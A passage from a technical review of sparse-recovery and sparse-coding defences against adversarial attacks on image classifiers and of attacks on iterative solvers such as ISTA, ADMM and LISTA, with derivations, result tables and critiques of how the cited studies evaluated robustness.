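With a classifier retrained on rebuilt images, the defence lost little accuracy under attacks that ignored the layer. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 90% on clean images and 86–89% under four kinds of attack. On ImageNet, it was 72% on clean images and 68–71% under attacks with a relative length of 0.06.

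Sun and colleagues attribute this success to the layer's removal of fine-grained patterns and to the difficulty of computing its gradient. The second reason no longer holds when an attacker uses a substitute for the gradient. Under such an attack, accuracy on ImageNet fell to 1%. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to about 8/255, it was 42%, but only when the layer was combined with adversarial training. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had kept 46% with adversarial training and no recovery layer, although the two architectures differ.

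They also tried an attack that changes the sparse code and rebuilds the image from it, so the dictionary can represent the perturbation. With this attack, one gradient-sign step with a relative length of 0.04 reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 25%. A step of the same length in pixels, computed without the layer, had left accuracy at 87%.

Yuan and He (2020), in *Ensemble Generative Cleaning with Feedback Loops for Defending Adversarial Attacks*, start with a simpler layer that applies a cosine transform, sets small coefficients to zero and leaves the others unchanged. A trained network then restores the lost detail over several rounds. Yuan and He argue that thresholding removes the perturbation because the perturbation's coefficients behave like white noise, but an attacker can concentrate it in a few large coefficients.

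They report 88.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a ten-step PGD attack with full access to the defence, and 85.8% when the attack uses a stand-in. These figures are hard to believe, since the best networks on RobustBench reached only 73.7% years later. The ten-step attack was also slightly less successful than a single gradient-sign step, which left 88.5%, although more steps along useful gradients should cause more errors. Their comparison also lists Sun and colleagues' 87–89% as white-box results, although those attacks did not account for the sparse coding layer.

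### Solving for all layers together

If every layer solves its own sparse coding problem, any error left in one code becomes part of the next layer's input. Cazenavette and colleagues try to avoid this build-up with deep pursuit, which computes the codes of all layers together. With z₀ = x for the image and zⱼ for the code of layer j, it minimises

½ Σⱼ ‖zⱼ₋₁ − Dⱼzⱼ‖² + Σⱼ λⱼ‖zⱼ‖₁ with every entry of every zⱼ ≥ 0,

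where ‖·‖₁ is the ℓ1 size. Each code appears in two of the squared terms. It has to rebuild the code before it, and the code after it has to rebuild it in turn. The gradient for layer j is therefore

−Dⱼᵀ(zⱼ₋₁ − Dⱼzⱼ) + (zⱼ − Dⱼ₊₁zⱼ₊₁).

The second part sends information from later layers back to earlier ones, which an ordinary network doesn't do when it classifies an image. The same approach works for networks with skip connections, which carry a layer's output past the next layers and are standard in modern architectures.

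On CIFAR-10, deep pursuit with skip connections resisted attacks better than separate iterations in each layer. Without skip connections, it needed more iterations to do equally well, because information moves through the network gradually. The only attack tested was a single gradient-sign step. The plain sparse coding networks described below also resist weak perturbations but fail completely under a PGD attack, so these results are weak evidence of robustness.

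The experiments also showed a problem with unrolling. Cazenavette and colleagues learned the step sizes during training and allowed them to exceed the safe limit of 1/L. In ten-iteration networks, the reconstruction error fell at first and then rose over the last few iterations. The researchers attribute this to the step sizes having been trained to improve classification. The trained layers therefore no longer solved the sparse coding problem accurately, so recovery theorems about its exact solution do not apply to their output.

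### A sparse coding network that keeps its accuracy

Dai, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Sparse Convolutional Model for Visual Recognition*, showed that sparse coding layers can work in a modern network without making it less accurate. They replaced the first convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 with a layer that minimises

½‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

and passes z to the rest of the network. The new network classified 95.2% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 95.5% for the original, and training was only about 6% slower. On ImageNet it was slightly more accurate than the original.

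The layer keeps its atoms at length 1 and sets the step size to 0.9/L, where L is the largest eigenvalue of DᵀD, so each step stays within the safe limit. It runs two iterations of the accelerated proximal gradient method, but the acceleration has no effect because the extrapolation weight is zero until the third iteration. The layer therefore takes two ordinary thresholding steps, one more than a standard layer. Increasing the iterations from two to eight raised ImageNet accuracy from 69.5% to 69.8% on clean images and from 29.2% to 30.9% under Gaussian noise.

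Dai and colleagues cite a recovery theorem to explain why the layer should resist disturbances. If the clean input has a sufficiently sparse code and λ is proportional to the length of the disturbance, the solution uses only atoms from the clean code, and its error is at most proportional to that length. The theorem covers any disturbance of limited length, including an attack. However, the trained codes are not nearly sparse enough for the theorem to apply. On CIFAR-10, only 52% of their entries are zero. The layer has 64 channels at 32 × 32 positions, or 65,536 entries, so about 31,000 are non-zero, ten times the number of values in the image. Many different codes of this size can rebuild the same image exactly.

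The theorem nevertheless suggests raising λ at test time when the input is noisy. Dai and colleagues add noise of various strengths to the training images, find the best λ for each strength, and fit a line that predicts the best λ from the size of the residual. The defender has to know the type of noise, because the line is different for each type.

| CIFAR-10 network | Gaussian noise, average | Gaussian noise, heaviest | PGD attack, ℓ∞ limit 8/255 | PGD attack, ℓ2 limit 0.5 |
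|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 44.4% | 23.5% | 0.01% | 29.5% |
| Sparse coding layer, λ = 0.1 | 50.6% | 27.9% | 0.11% | 30.0% |
| Sparse coding layer, λ adjusted | 64.9% | 48.8% | 35.2% | 62.8% |

The improvement under random noise is large. The improvement under attack in the last row is misleading because the attack was non-adaptive. Dai and colleagues computed the perturbations for the network with λ = 0.1 and then changed λ.

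Hou and colleagues replaced every convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 with a sparse coding layer, instead of only the first. Under the heaviest random noise, tuning λ raised accuracy from 24% to 33%, while a standard network reached 17%. Against attacks, tuning λ helps only if the attacker does not know the new value. Under an adaptive PGD attack with a limit of 8/255, it raised accuracy only from 0.01% to 0.13%.

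### Adding an ℓ1 reconstruction term

Hou and colleagues blame the squared reconstruction error. Squaring gives large residuals a disproportionate influence, so a few badly corrupted inputs can distort the whole code. They first replace the squared error with the ℓ1 size of the residual, and then combine the two in what they call elastic dictionary learning:

(β/2)‖x − Dz‖² + ((1 − β)/2)‖x − Dz‖₁ + λ‖z‖₁.

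Each layer learns its own β between the two kinds of error.

The proximal gradient method needs a smooth data-fit term, but the ℓ1 size of the residual has corners. A quadratic upper bound gets round this. Let a be one entry of the residual, and let a₀ be its value at the current code. Since (|a| − |a₀|)² cannot be negative, 2|a||a₀| is at most a² + a₀². Dividing by 2|a₀| gives

|a| ≤ a²/(2|a₀|) + |a₀|/2.

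The right-hand side is a parabola that touches |a| at the current value and lies on or above it everywhere else. Adding these parabolas over all entries replaces the ℓ1 size with a weighted sum of squares, in which each entry has the weight w = 1/(2|a₀|). The gradient of the two reconstruction terms then becomes

−Dᵀ[ (β + (1 − β)w) ⊙ r ], with r = x − Dz,

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Soft thresholding handles the remaining penalty, so one iteration is

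z ← soft( z + tDᵀ[ (β + (1 − β)w) ⊙ r ], tλ ),

where soft(·, tλ) is soft thresholding by tλ. The layer recomputes the weights from the new residual before each iteration. Setting every weight to 1 gives back ordinary sparse coding.

A residual of exactly zero would have an infinite weight, so Hou and colleagues add a small constant ε to the magnitude of every residual:

w = 1/(2(|r| + ε)).

With β = 0 and ε = 0.001, for example, a residual of 0.5 pulls on the code with strength w·|r| = 0.50, and a residual of 0.01 pulls with strength 0.45. Under squared error, the strengths would be 0.5 and 0.01. The weights therefore stop one large residual from outweighing many small ones, mainly by strengthening the pull of the small ones.

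### Whether the iteration must make progress

The paper's convergence argument uses an upper bound on the reconstruction error that equals the error at the old code. The error at the new code is at most the bound there, which is at most the bound at the old code, so the error does not increase. The second inequality holds if each iteration minimises the bound. The algorithm instead takes a single proximal gradient step, which is certain to lower the bound only if the step size is small enough.

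The weights make the safe step size very small. With the same ε, a residual near zero has a weight of about 500, so L can be up to 500 times larger than in ordinary sparse coding. Suppose a layer has a single atom of length 1, no sparsity penalty and β = 0. A step size of 1 is safe for the squared error, but with the weights it takes a residual of 0.01 to 0.01 − 0.45 = −0.44, which makes the error 44 times as large. A step size of 1/500 would always be safe, but it would lower a residual of 0.5 by only 0.001 per iteration, too little to be useful in a layer that runs a handful of iterations.

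The argument also omits the sparsity penalty. Even exact minimisation would only guarantee that the sum of the reconstruction error and the penalty falls, so the reconstruction error alone could rise.

In practice the algorithm behaves better than the argument guarantees. Hou and colleagues plotted the objective for their networks and found that it fell quickly and levelled off within three iterations. This supports using the layer, but they showed it only for particular trained networks, not for the algorithm in general.

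### Outliers and perturbations that change every pixel

The ℓ1 error suits disturbances that change a few entries by large amounts and leave the rest unchanged, but an ℓ∞ attack need not have this form.

If the only atom is a uniform patch and sparsity plays no role, minimizing the squared error sets the recovered brightness to the mean of the pixels, and minimizing the ℓ1 error sets it to the median. Suppose an attacker alters a patch of nine pixels that all have brightness 0.5. If the attacker raises one pixel to 1, the mean increases by 0.056 and the median stays at 0.5. Raising all nine pixels by 0.03 increases both by 0.03. Raising five pixels by 0.03 and lowering the other four by 0.03 increases the mean by only 0.003 but the median by the full 0.03. The ℓ1 error is therefore much better in the first case and much worse in the last, where the changes are within the usual ℓ∞ limit.

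The theoretical analysis by Hou and colleagues points to a similar weakness. They use an influence function, which measures how fast an output changes when a small contamination enters the input, and apply it to the weighted residual in the first iteration. Relative to the squared error, the ℓ1 version multiplies the sensitivity of each entry by

2εw² = ε/(2(|r| + ε)²).

If ε is again 0.001, the factor is 0.002 for a residual of 0.5, so further changes to that entry have almost no effect on the layer's output. For a residual of zero, the factor is 500, and it falls below 1 only when the residual exceeds about 0.021. The analysis therefore supports the claim that the layer is less sensitive to outliers, but it also shows that the layer is more sensitive to entries that already fit well. An ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 is about 0.031, so many of the residuals in an attacked image could be small enough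 for the factor to exceed 1.

The outlier model may be more realistic deeper in the network, where the layers rebuild features instead of pixels. No limit applies to the change in a single feature, and a small change to every pixel can add up to a large change in a few features. Hou and colleagues also observed that attacks on the ordinary sparse coding network produced conspicuous outliers.

Without adversarial training, the ℓ1 version on its own had the following accuracies on CIFAR-10 under the PGD attack.

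| ℓ∞ limit | Squared error | ℓ1 error |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 93.4% | 83.3% |
| 1/255 | 59.3% | 64.2% |
| 2/255 | 12.6% | 37.8% |
| 4/255 | 0.3% | 8.1% |
| 8/255 | 0.01% | 0.20% |

The ℓ1 error helps against weak attacks but lowers accuracy on clean images by ten percentage points. At the standard limit of 8/255, neither version offers any protection. The elastic combination is meant to recover the lost accuracy.

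### Results with adversarial training

For their main results, Hou and colleagues therefore combined the elastic layers with adversarial training, using several existing methods to train ResNet-18 networks. TRADES penalises differences between a network's predictions on clean and attacked images. HAT adds deliberately mislabelled examples to avoid losing more clean accuracy than necessary. PORT adds images from a generative model to the training data. The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

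| Training method | Limit | Standard layers | Squared error | Elastic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD attacks | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 42.1% | 43.7% | 52.9% |
| TRADES | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 36.4% | 34.9% | 47.2% |
| HAT | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 53.2% | 54.3% | 59.1% |
| PORT | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 55.1% | 54.0% | 56.3% |
| HAT | ℓ2, 0.5 | 72.9% | 66.8% | 73.2% |
| PORT | ℓ2, 0.5 | 73.8% | 71.8% | 72.2% |

Ordinary sparse coding layers, which use the squared error, make little difference under the ℓ∞ limit and reduce accuracy under the ℓ2 limit. The elastic layers improve every network under the ℓ∞ limit, usually without much effect on clean accuracy. Clean accuracy rises from 86.0% to 86.8% for HAT and falls from 84.6% to 82.8% for PORT.

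The gain is smallest where the original network is strongest. It is almost 11 percentage points for training on PGD attacks, 6 for HAT and 1 for PORT. The gain for PORT may be due to chance, because most of the AutoAttack scores for the sparse coding networks are multiples of 0.1%, which suggests tests on 1,000 images and a margin of error of about three points. Under the ℓ2 limit of 0.5, the elastic layers lower PORT's accuracy by 1.6 points and leave HAT's almost unchanged. They help at larger ℓ2 limits, raising PORT's accuracy from 48.1% to 52.4% at a limit of 1.

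Overfitting explains part of this pattern. In adversarial training, accuracy on attacked test images often peaks and then declines while accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising. With PGD attacks, the standard network fell from a peak of 48.0% to 44.9% at the end of training. The network with squared-error layers fell from 50.5% to 44.0%, and the one with elastic layers fell only from 55.7% to 54.9%. The elastic layers' advantage over the standard network is therefore 10 points at the end of training, but about 8 when each network is measured at its peak. PORT's generated images also reduce overfitting, which may be why the layers add so little to PORT.

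Hou and colleagues call the results state of the art, but the comparison covers only ResNet-18 networks, and larger networks on RobustBench had already performed much better.

The layers also take more time. With 14 of them, classification took 21.9 milliseconds, compared with 15.4 for ordinary sparse coding layers and 7.8 for the standard network. Adversarial training runs the network repeatedly to attack each batch of images, so training probably also takes almost three times as long as with the standard network. To limit the extra time, Hou and colleagues train with the squared error for 150 epochs (passes through the training data) and switch to the elastic version for the last 50.

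### Checks for misleading gradients

Soft thresholding can hide useful gradients from a PGD attack, so Hou and colleagues ran two checks. In the first, they estimated gradients by changing the input slightly and measuring the change in the output. For networks with 3 to 50 layers, these estimates differed from the gradients the software computed by at most 0.15%. In the second, they attacked the network after replacing soft thresholding with the identity function on the backward pass only. With perturbations limited to 8/255, accuracy was 53.2% with the replacement and 53.3% without it.

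Both checks are useful, but neither rules out that the gradient could mislead an attack. The first confirms that the gradient is correct at a point, but a correct gradient can still poorly predict what happens a full attack step away. The second replaces soft thresholding but keeps the weights w, which change sharply when a residual close to zero moves by a few times ε. If ε is about 0.001, a typical PGD step is larger than that.

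Results at higher limits suggest that the gradients do mislead the attack. The table shows the network trained with HAT.

| ℓ∞ limit | PGD, standard | PGD, elastic | AutoAttack, standard | AutoAttack, elastic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 56.3% | 62.5% | 53.2% | 59.1% |
| 16/255 | 25.8% | 44.7% | 17.2% | 29.9% |
| 32/255 | 6.1% | 33.7% | 0.6% | 2.1% |

At a limit of 32/255, the elastic network scores 33.7% under the PGD attack but 2.1% under AutoAttack, so most of its apparent robustness at this limit is a failure of the PGD attack. Using the stand-in for soft thresholding does not fix the attack. With the stand-in, the network trained with PGD attacks still had 23.5% accuracy at 32/255 and 12.4% at 64/255, a limit equal to a quarter of the full brightness range.

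At the standard limit of 8/255, the gap between the two attacks is about three points with or without the elastic layers, so there is no such sign of trouble. Some doubt remains because three of AutoAttack's four attacks use the same gradients. A more direct test would use the real weights on the forward pass and smoothed weights, for example with a larger ε, on the backward pass.

### Whether the layer recovers the image

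Hou and colleagues also present the elastic layer as a way to separate an attacked image into a clean image and a perturbation. The average ℓ2 distance between the estimated and true perturbations was 2.69 when the attack targeted the elastic network itself, 2.93 when the perturbations were computed on a standard ResNet, and 2.85 when they were computed on an ordinary sparse coding network. They conclude that the layer adapts to the attack and neutralises it.

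The size of the error suggests otherwise. Under the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255, a perturbation has an ℓ2 size of at most 1.7. The estimated image and the estimated perturbation add up to the input, so both have the same ℓ2 error, 2.7. If the experiment used that limit, the recovered image was further from the clean image than the attacked image was, and estimating no perturbation would have been more accurate. The largest error in a single pixel value averaged 0.15, almost five times the limit.

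The elastic layers must then improve classification in some way other than restoring the pixels, possibly by stopping the disturbance from growing inside the network. Hou and colleagues compared the features that clean and attacked images produce in each layer. The difference was smaller in the elastic network than in the one with squared error, especially in the deeper layers.

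## Attacks on the recovery algorithm itself

The attacks so far aimed to make the classifier output a wrong label. An attacker can also ignore the classifier and try to change the recovered signal as much as possible. This tests the solver alone, and it can be applied even to solvers that were not trained on data. The solution that proximal gradient steps lead to may be unstable even though each step is stable.

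### Why each step is stable

An operator is non-expansive if it never increases the distance between two inputs. Udell (2025), in *Lecture 14*, gives a short proof that the proximal operator of any convex penalty g has this property. Let the operator send x to u and y to v. Because u minimises g(u) + ½‖u − x‖², the vector x − u is a subgradient of g at u, which means that

g(v) ≥ g(u) + (x − u)·(v − u).

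The same inequality holds with the two pairs exchanged. Adding the two inequalities cancels g and leaves

(x − y)·(u − v) ≥ ‖u − v‖².

The left side is at most ‖x − y‖‖u − v‖, so ‖u − v‖ is at most ‖x − y‖. For example, soft thresholding with threshold 1 sends 3 and 1.2 to 2 and 0.2, which keeps the distance between them at 1.8. It sends 1.2 and −0.5 to 0.2 and 0, which reduces the distance from 1.7 to 0.2.

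The gradient step on a convex data fit is also non-expansive if the step size t is at most 2/L. A full proximal gradient iteration therefore never increases the distance between two estimates if both use the same data. But an attacker changes the data, which every iteration uses again. For the data fit ½‖x − Dz‖², a perturbation δ of x adds tDᵀδ to the estimate before thresholding in each iteration. These additions accumulate if the iteration shrinks earlier differences only slightly.

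### A two-variable example

Let D have the columns (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), which point in nearly the same direction, and minimise

½‖x − Dz‖² + 0.1·‖z‖₁.

The clean data are (2, 0.1), the sum of the two columns, and the minimiser is z = (0.9, 1). When the attacker raises the second entry of the data by 0.05, the minimiser moves to (0.4, 1.5), a distance of 0.71, which is 14 times the length of the perturbation.

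The table shows proximal gradient iterations from zero with step size 0.49, just below 1/L.

| Iterations | Clean data | Attacked data | Distance between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | (0.95, 0.95) | (0.94, 0.97) | 0.02 |
| 100 | (0.94, 0.96) | (0.83, 1.07) | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | (0.90, 1.00) | (0.45, 1.45) | 0.65 |
| Limit | (0.9, 1) | (0.4, 1.5) | 0.71 |

The singular values of D are 1.42 and 0.07. Their ratio, the condition number, is 20, and the largest possible amplification is 1/0.07, or about 14. Stopping after ten iterations resists the attack only because the result does not yet distinguish the attacked code from (0.5, 1.5). That code produces exactly the same data as the attack, so ten iterations return (0.94, 0.97) in both cases. *Robustness and Exploration of Variational and Machine Learning Approaches to Inverse Problems* (Auras, Gandikota and colleagues, 2024) makes the general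 point that a method with a small fixed limit on amplification cannot accurately invert a badly conditioned problem.

The ℓ1 penalty does not reduce the amplification here. Berk, Brugiapaglia and Hoheisel (2022), in *LASSO reloaded*, show that a small change δ in the data moves the non-zero entries of the solution by

(D_IᵀD_I)⁻¹D_Iᵀδ,

where D_I contains only the columns in use. The formula holds if those columns are independent and no unused entry is exactly at its threshold. It does not contain the penalty's weight, so the penalty helps only by removing columns. With data (2, −0.05), for instance, the solution is (1.9, 0), and a small change in the data then moves it by no more than the change itself.

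### What stays put when the solution moves

In the example, the rebuilt signal Dz moves only from (1.9, 0.1) to (1.9, 0.15), exactly as far as the data. In general, it may move less than the data but never more. For two inputs x₁ and x₂ with solutions z₁ and z₂, Auras and colleagues derive

½‖x₁ − x₂‖² ≥ ½‖Dz₁ − Dz₂‖² + B(z₁, z₂),

for any convex penalty. Here B is the symmetric Bregman distance, which multiplies the difference between the penalty's subgradients at the two solutions by the difference between the solutions. It is never negative, which gives the limit on Dz. But B can be a weak measure of distance. For the ℓ1 penalty it is zero whenever the non-zero entries keep their positions and signs, as they do in the example, even though the codes are 0.71 apart.

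An exact solver therefore cannot amplify the perturbation if the classifier receives the whole rebuilt image, as in the layer of Sun and colleagues. This guarantee does not hold if the classifier receives the code or only part of the rebuilt image. For example, the first column of D could be an image and the second an attack, as in the two-dictionary method. The sum of the two parts is then stable, but the small change moves most of the image into the attack part, so the recovered image drops from 0.9 to 0.4 times the first column.

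Auras and colleagues illustrate the difference with piecewise constant signals of 1,024 values, recovered from 512 random measurements under an ℓ∞ attack of size 0.2. A method that penalises squared differences between neighbouring values was very sensitive to the attack when the penalty weight was set for the best accuracy without one. A much larger weight made the method more stable but smoothed the signal too much. Total variation recovered the signal almost perfectly without an attack. Under attack, its output changed visibly, but every jump kept its position and direction.

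These measures help to explain a disagreement about the robustness of classical methods. *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes total variation minimisation as provably robust because, under suitable assumptions about the measurements, its error grows nearly optimally with the size of the disturbance. Such a bound still allows an attack to cause some damage. Other researchers had found that perturbations made for neural networks did not affect ℓ1 methods, and concluded that the classical methods were more robust. Their test was non-adaptive and had the same weakness as non-adaptive tests of defences. According to Auras and colleagues, later studies attacked the classical methods directly and found them vulnerable too.

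### An attack moves the minimum

Sofer, Shaked and colleagues (2025) systematically studied attacks on iterative solvers in *Unveiling and Mitigating Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Iterative Optimizers*. They treat the solver as a function from data to solution and differentiate it like a neural network. The attack changes the objective from F(x, z) to F(x + δ, z), so a solver that runs to convergence finds a minimum of the perturbed objective instead of the original one.

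For plain least squares with more measurements than unknowns, a perturbation δ of the measurements moves the solution by exactly (DᵀD)⁻¹Dᵀδ. The worst ℓ2 perturbation of length ε moves it by ε divided by the smallest singular value of D. In the published proposition, the distance is squared but the bound is not, though the proof gives this result once both sides are squared. The paper's sparse recovery experiment has fewer measurements than unknowns, so the result does not cover it. The formula from Berk and colleagues does, as long as the set of non-zero entries stays the same.

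Sofer and colleagues used repeated gradient-sign steps to attack the iterative soft thresholding algorithm (ISTA), the proximal gradient method for the ℓ1 penalty. The unknown signal had 1,500 entries, of which five were non-zero with a standard deviation of 0.5. The solver received 256 random measurements with noise of standard deviation 0.01. A perturbation of 0.025 per measurement, about 2% of a typical measurement, was almost invisible in a plot of the data, but it slowed convergence and led ISTA to a substantially different solution. Averages over 1,200 trials, with perturbation limits from 0.005 to 0.085, showed that ISTA and the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM) were both sensitive to the attack, with small differences between them.

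The choice of penalty weight may explain part of this sensitivity. A perturbation of 0.025 has an ℓ2 norm of at most 0.4. The five correct columns of the measurement matrix have a smallest singular value of about 14, so if the solver used only those columns, the solution could move by about 0.03 at most, compared with a signal norm of about 1.1. Larger movements require false non-zero entries. The penalty weight was 0.01, whereas the random noise alone typically has an inner product of about 0.16 with an unused column. The solver therefore has to use many extra columns to fit the noise, and it can also use them to fit the attack. A larger weight would suppress the extra columns but also shrink the genuine entries.

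### Splitting faces into low-rank and sparse parts

The second experiment splits a set of images into a low-rank part and a sparse part, with fixed limits on the rank and the number of non-zero entries. On 11 photographs of one person, the low-rank part should contain an expressionless face and the sparse part the expressions. An attack of size 0.07 barely changed the photographs but blurred the eyes and mouth in the output. Sofer and colleagues also attacked simulated matrices, running 100 trials at each attack size limit from 0.003 to 0.03, and again found that small perturbations changed the result.

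This solver lacks a basic protection of the convex case, because projecting onto a set with limited rank or a limited number of non-zero entries can turn a small change in the input into a large change in the output. For example, hard thresholding that keeps one entry turns (1, 0.99) into (1, 0) and (1, 1.01) into (0, 1.01). The inputs are 0.02 apart, but the outputs are 1.42 apart. Soft thresholding, which is used in the convex case, never increases the distance between two inputs.

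A third experiment, on antenna settings for a radio transmitter, compares an attack with random interference. A conventional jammer would have to raise the noise power by more than 50% to do as much damage as a perturbation of size 0.15.

### How learning changes the sensitivity

Each of the T iterations of an unrolled proximal gradient method has the form

zₜ₊₁ = prox( Mₜzₜ + Bₜx ).

In the classical method, Mₜ = I − μDᵀD and Bₜ = μDᵀ, where μ is the step size. In the learned version, training can change both matrices at every iteration. Sofer and colleagues prove that a perturbation δ moves the final output by at most C‖δ‖, with

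C = Σₜ ‖Bₜ‖ · ‖Mₜ₊₁‖ · … · ‖M_T₋₁‖,

where t runs from 0 to T − 1 and the norm of a matrix is its largest singular value. The proof follows the perturbation through the iterations. At step t, the data add a change of at most ‖Bₜ‖‖δ‖, each later matrix multiplies it by at most its norm, and the proximal operators never enlarge it. The published formula also multiplies each term by the step size, although the paper's definition of Bₜ already includes it.

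With five iterations and every ‖Bₜ‖ equal to b, C is 5b if each Mₜ has norm 1 and 13.2b if training raises those norms to 1.5. Training can therefore make the guarantee much worse or better. But C is an upper bound and can be far too high. In the two-variable example, it approaches 284 as the iterations continue, while the true worst amplification is 14. The bound is this loose because it combines the largest possible addition with the slowest possible decay, even though these occur in different directions. The paper's corresponding bound for ADMM is looser still. With the standard step size of 1 and fewer measurements than unknowns, six iterations give a factor of 15,625 before multiplying by the norm of Bₜ.

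The experiments compared ISTA, run to convergence, with LISTA, a learned version with five iterations. Under attack, ordinary LISTA had the largest error of the methods tested. It was trained for accuracy on data with random noise, which does little to limit the effect of the worst perturbation. Sofer and colleagues then trained LISTA adversarially, choosing parameters that minimise the error on attacked data. This version was less sensitive than both ISTA and ordinary LISTA. Adversarial training also lowered C, although the training objective did not include it.

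On clean data, LISTA trained against weak attacks was about as accurate as fully converged ISTA, and sometimes more accurate. Training against stronger attacks reduced clean accuracy, but the added error was about ten times smaller than the error caused by attacks. Tests with two other attacks, one with momentum and one by Carlini and Wagner, gave the same ranking. Those tests used the same attack for training and evaluation, so they provide little evidence about resistance to an unfamiliar attack.

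Learning does not always increase sensitivity. A learned ADMM with six iterations was less sensitive than ordinary ADMM, even without adversarial training. Adversarial training made it even more robust, but less accurate on clean data.

An attacker who doesn't know the exact recovery algorithm could try perturbations made for a substitute denoiser. Ning, Sun and colleagues (2024) found in *Adversarial Transferability in Deep Denoising Models* that perturbations made for one denoising network usually transfer to others, including unrolled networks and plug-and-play methods, while transfer between classifiers is much weaker. The researchers attribute the transfer between denoisers to training on the same Gaussian noise, which in high dimensions occupies a small part of the space of possible noise. A tiny change can move an input outside that part, where none of the networks has had much training.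 However, these experiments measured image quality, not classification.

### Generalisation to new attacked images

Adversarial training reduces errors on attacked training data, but the benefit might not extend to new data. Kouni (2025), in *Adversarial Generalization of Unfolding (Model-based) Networks*, bounds the difference between a network's average squared error on attacked training images and its expected error on new attacked images. The network unrolls ADMM to recover an image from a small number of random measurements. It learns a transform W with N rows that should make the transformed image sparse. If N is larger than the number of pixels, W is overcomplete, and this is the sense in which the network is overparameterised. For K layers, m training images and ℓ2 attacks of size ε, the bound grows roughly as

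√( N·K·log(1 + ε) / m ).

Quadrupling the training set halves the bound, and quadrupling N doubles it. Raising ε from 0.1 to 1 multiplies the bound by only 2.7, whereas earlier bounds for general networks grow in proportion to ε and to the product of the layers' norms. Kouni obtains slower growth by first bounding how much the attacked output changes when W changes. This intermediate bound is exponential in the number of layers and linear in ε, but it appears inside a logarithm in the final bound.

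The short formula omits constants, so it should not be taken literally at ε = 0, where it would give zero generalisation error. The proof also assumes a one-step attack along the gradient, bounded outputs, and a loss gradient whose size never falls below some positive value.

The experiments used greyscale versions of CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, with 256 measurements per 1,024-pixel image. The table compares the overcomplete network (N = 10,240) to ISTA-net, an unrolled network with an orthogonal transform. Both had ten layers, and the networks in each row were trained against attacks of that row's size.

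| Attack size on CIFAR-10 | Overcomplete, clean error | Overcomplete, attacked error | Overcomplete, generalisation error | ISTA-net, clean error | ISTA-net, attacked error | ISTA-net, generalisation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.019 | 0.020 | 0.00002 | 0.021 | 0.023 | 0.0070 |
| 0.1 | 0.023 | 0.025 | 0.00004 | 0.027 | 0.047 | 0.0055 |
| 1 | 0.026 | 0.034 | 0.00012 | 0.229 | 0.229 | 0.0015 |

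For the overcomplete network, the generalisation error rises about sixfold from the first row to the last, while the formula predicts about eightfold. A ten-step PGD attack, which the theorem does not cover, gave a similar pattern. A small generalisation error means only that a network does about equally well on training images and new ones, and it may do badly on both. ISTA-net's generalisation error falls as attacks grow, but at size 1 its reconstructions are very poor with or without an attack.

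The smallest attack is a very mild test because the measurements already contained random noise with a typical length of 0.16, sixteen times the attack's length. The results for the two larger attacks are better evidence of robustness.

Overparameterisation helped in practice, with errors on both clean and attacked images falling as Kouni increased N. The theorem does not explain this, since its bound grows with N and concerns the generalisation error, not the error itself. The experiment that varies N within one network is more convincing than the comparison with ISTA-net, which does not isolate the effect because the networks unroll different algorithms and the overcomplete transform has ten times as many entries.

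### From recovered signals to class labels

None of these experiments includes a classifier. Kouni notes that accuracy does not apply to networks that return an image, and Auras and colleagues distinguish robustness in reconstruction from robustness in classification. A reconstruction should change gradually with its input, whereas a classifier fails when the input crosses a decision boundary.

Stability gives a limited guarantee. If the classifier is correct for every image within distance r of the recovered clean image, then a non-expansive recovery step protects against every ℓ2 attack shorter than r. If recovery can amplify a perturbation by up to a factor of 14, the guaranteed protection shrinks to r/14. Even a non-expansive step adds nothing to the classifier's own margin. To improve the guarantee, recovery has to shrink perturbations more than it shrinks the distances between images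 of different classes.

Low reconstruction error is not enough for this. If Kouni's errors are averages per pixel, as their size suggests, an error of 0.019 puts the recovered image at a typical ℓ2 distance of 4.4 from the original. An ℓ∞ attack of 8/255 moves the same greyscale image an ℓ2 distance of at most 1.0, yet can fool an ordinary classifier. The recovered image is therefore much further from the original than the attacked image is, although its errors need not point in a harmful direction.

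The attack technique carries over more directly. Sofer and colleagues computed useful gradients through classical solvers, as Tramèr and colleagues had done through the sparse Fourier defence. Adversarial training of the solver also carries over if the training loss measures classification instead of distance, as it did when Hou and colleagues adversarially trained sparse coding layers.

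## Whether real perturbations fit the assumptions, and how the methods compare

The seven cases differ in what they assume, what their developers could prove, and how hard anyone has tried to break them.

| Case | Assumption about the image | Assumption about the perturbation | Algorithm | Guarantee | Hardest data set | Did the attacker know of the recovery step? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few altered pixels | A few large frequency coefficients | A few changed pixels | Iterative hard thresholding | Error bound, for very few coefficients and pixels | CIFAR-10 | Only in a later test, which defeated it |
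| Smooth or low-rank images | Piecewise smooth, or few row patterns | None stated | Split Bregman method, singular value thresholding | None for attacked photographs | ImageNet | In later tests, which defeated total variation and weakened ME-Net |
| Two dictionaries | Combination of training images of one class | Combination of known attacks of one type | Active-set method with a block penalty | Right class and attack type, under an angle condition | CIFAR-10 | No |
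| Image generator | Output of the generator | None, or a combination of known attacks | Gradient steps on the latent code, proximal steps on the attack | Convergence to a minimum, under unproved conditions | CIFAR-10 | Yes for Defense-GAN, which failed; no for the newer method |
| Diffusion models | Plausible to a trained denoiser | Small, or of a known type | Adding noise and denoising, or minimising a reconstruction error | None for the class of the result | ImageNet | Yes, in the best tests |
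| Sparse coding layers | Sparse code in a learned dictionary | Small, or large in a few entries | Unrolled soft thresholding | Error bound, for much sparser codes | ImageNet; CIFAR-10 for elastic layers | Yes |
| Solvers under attack | Sparse or low-rank signal | Small | Proximal gradient method, ADMM and learned versions | Limit on how far the output moves | Greyscale CIFAR-10, with no classifier | Yes |

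None of the guarantees in the first six rows ensures a correct label on the data set listed in the same row. Better proofs might close part of this gap, but two simple arguments show that there is a limit to what any proof could establish.

### Two images with one midpoint

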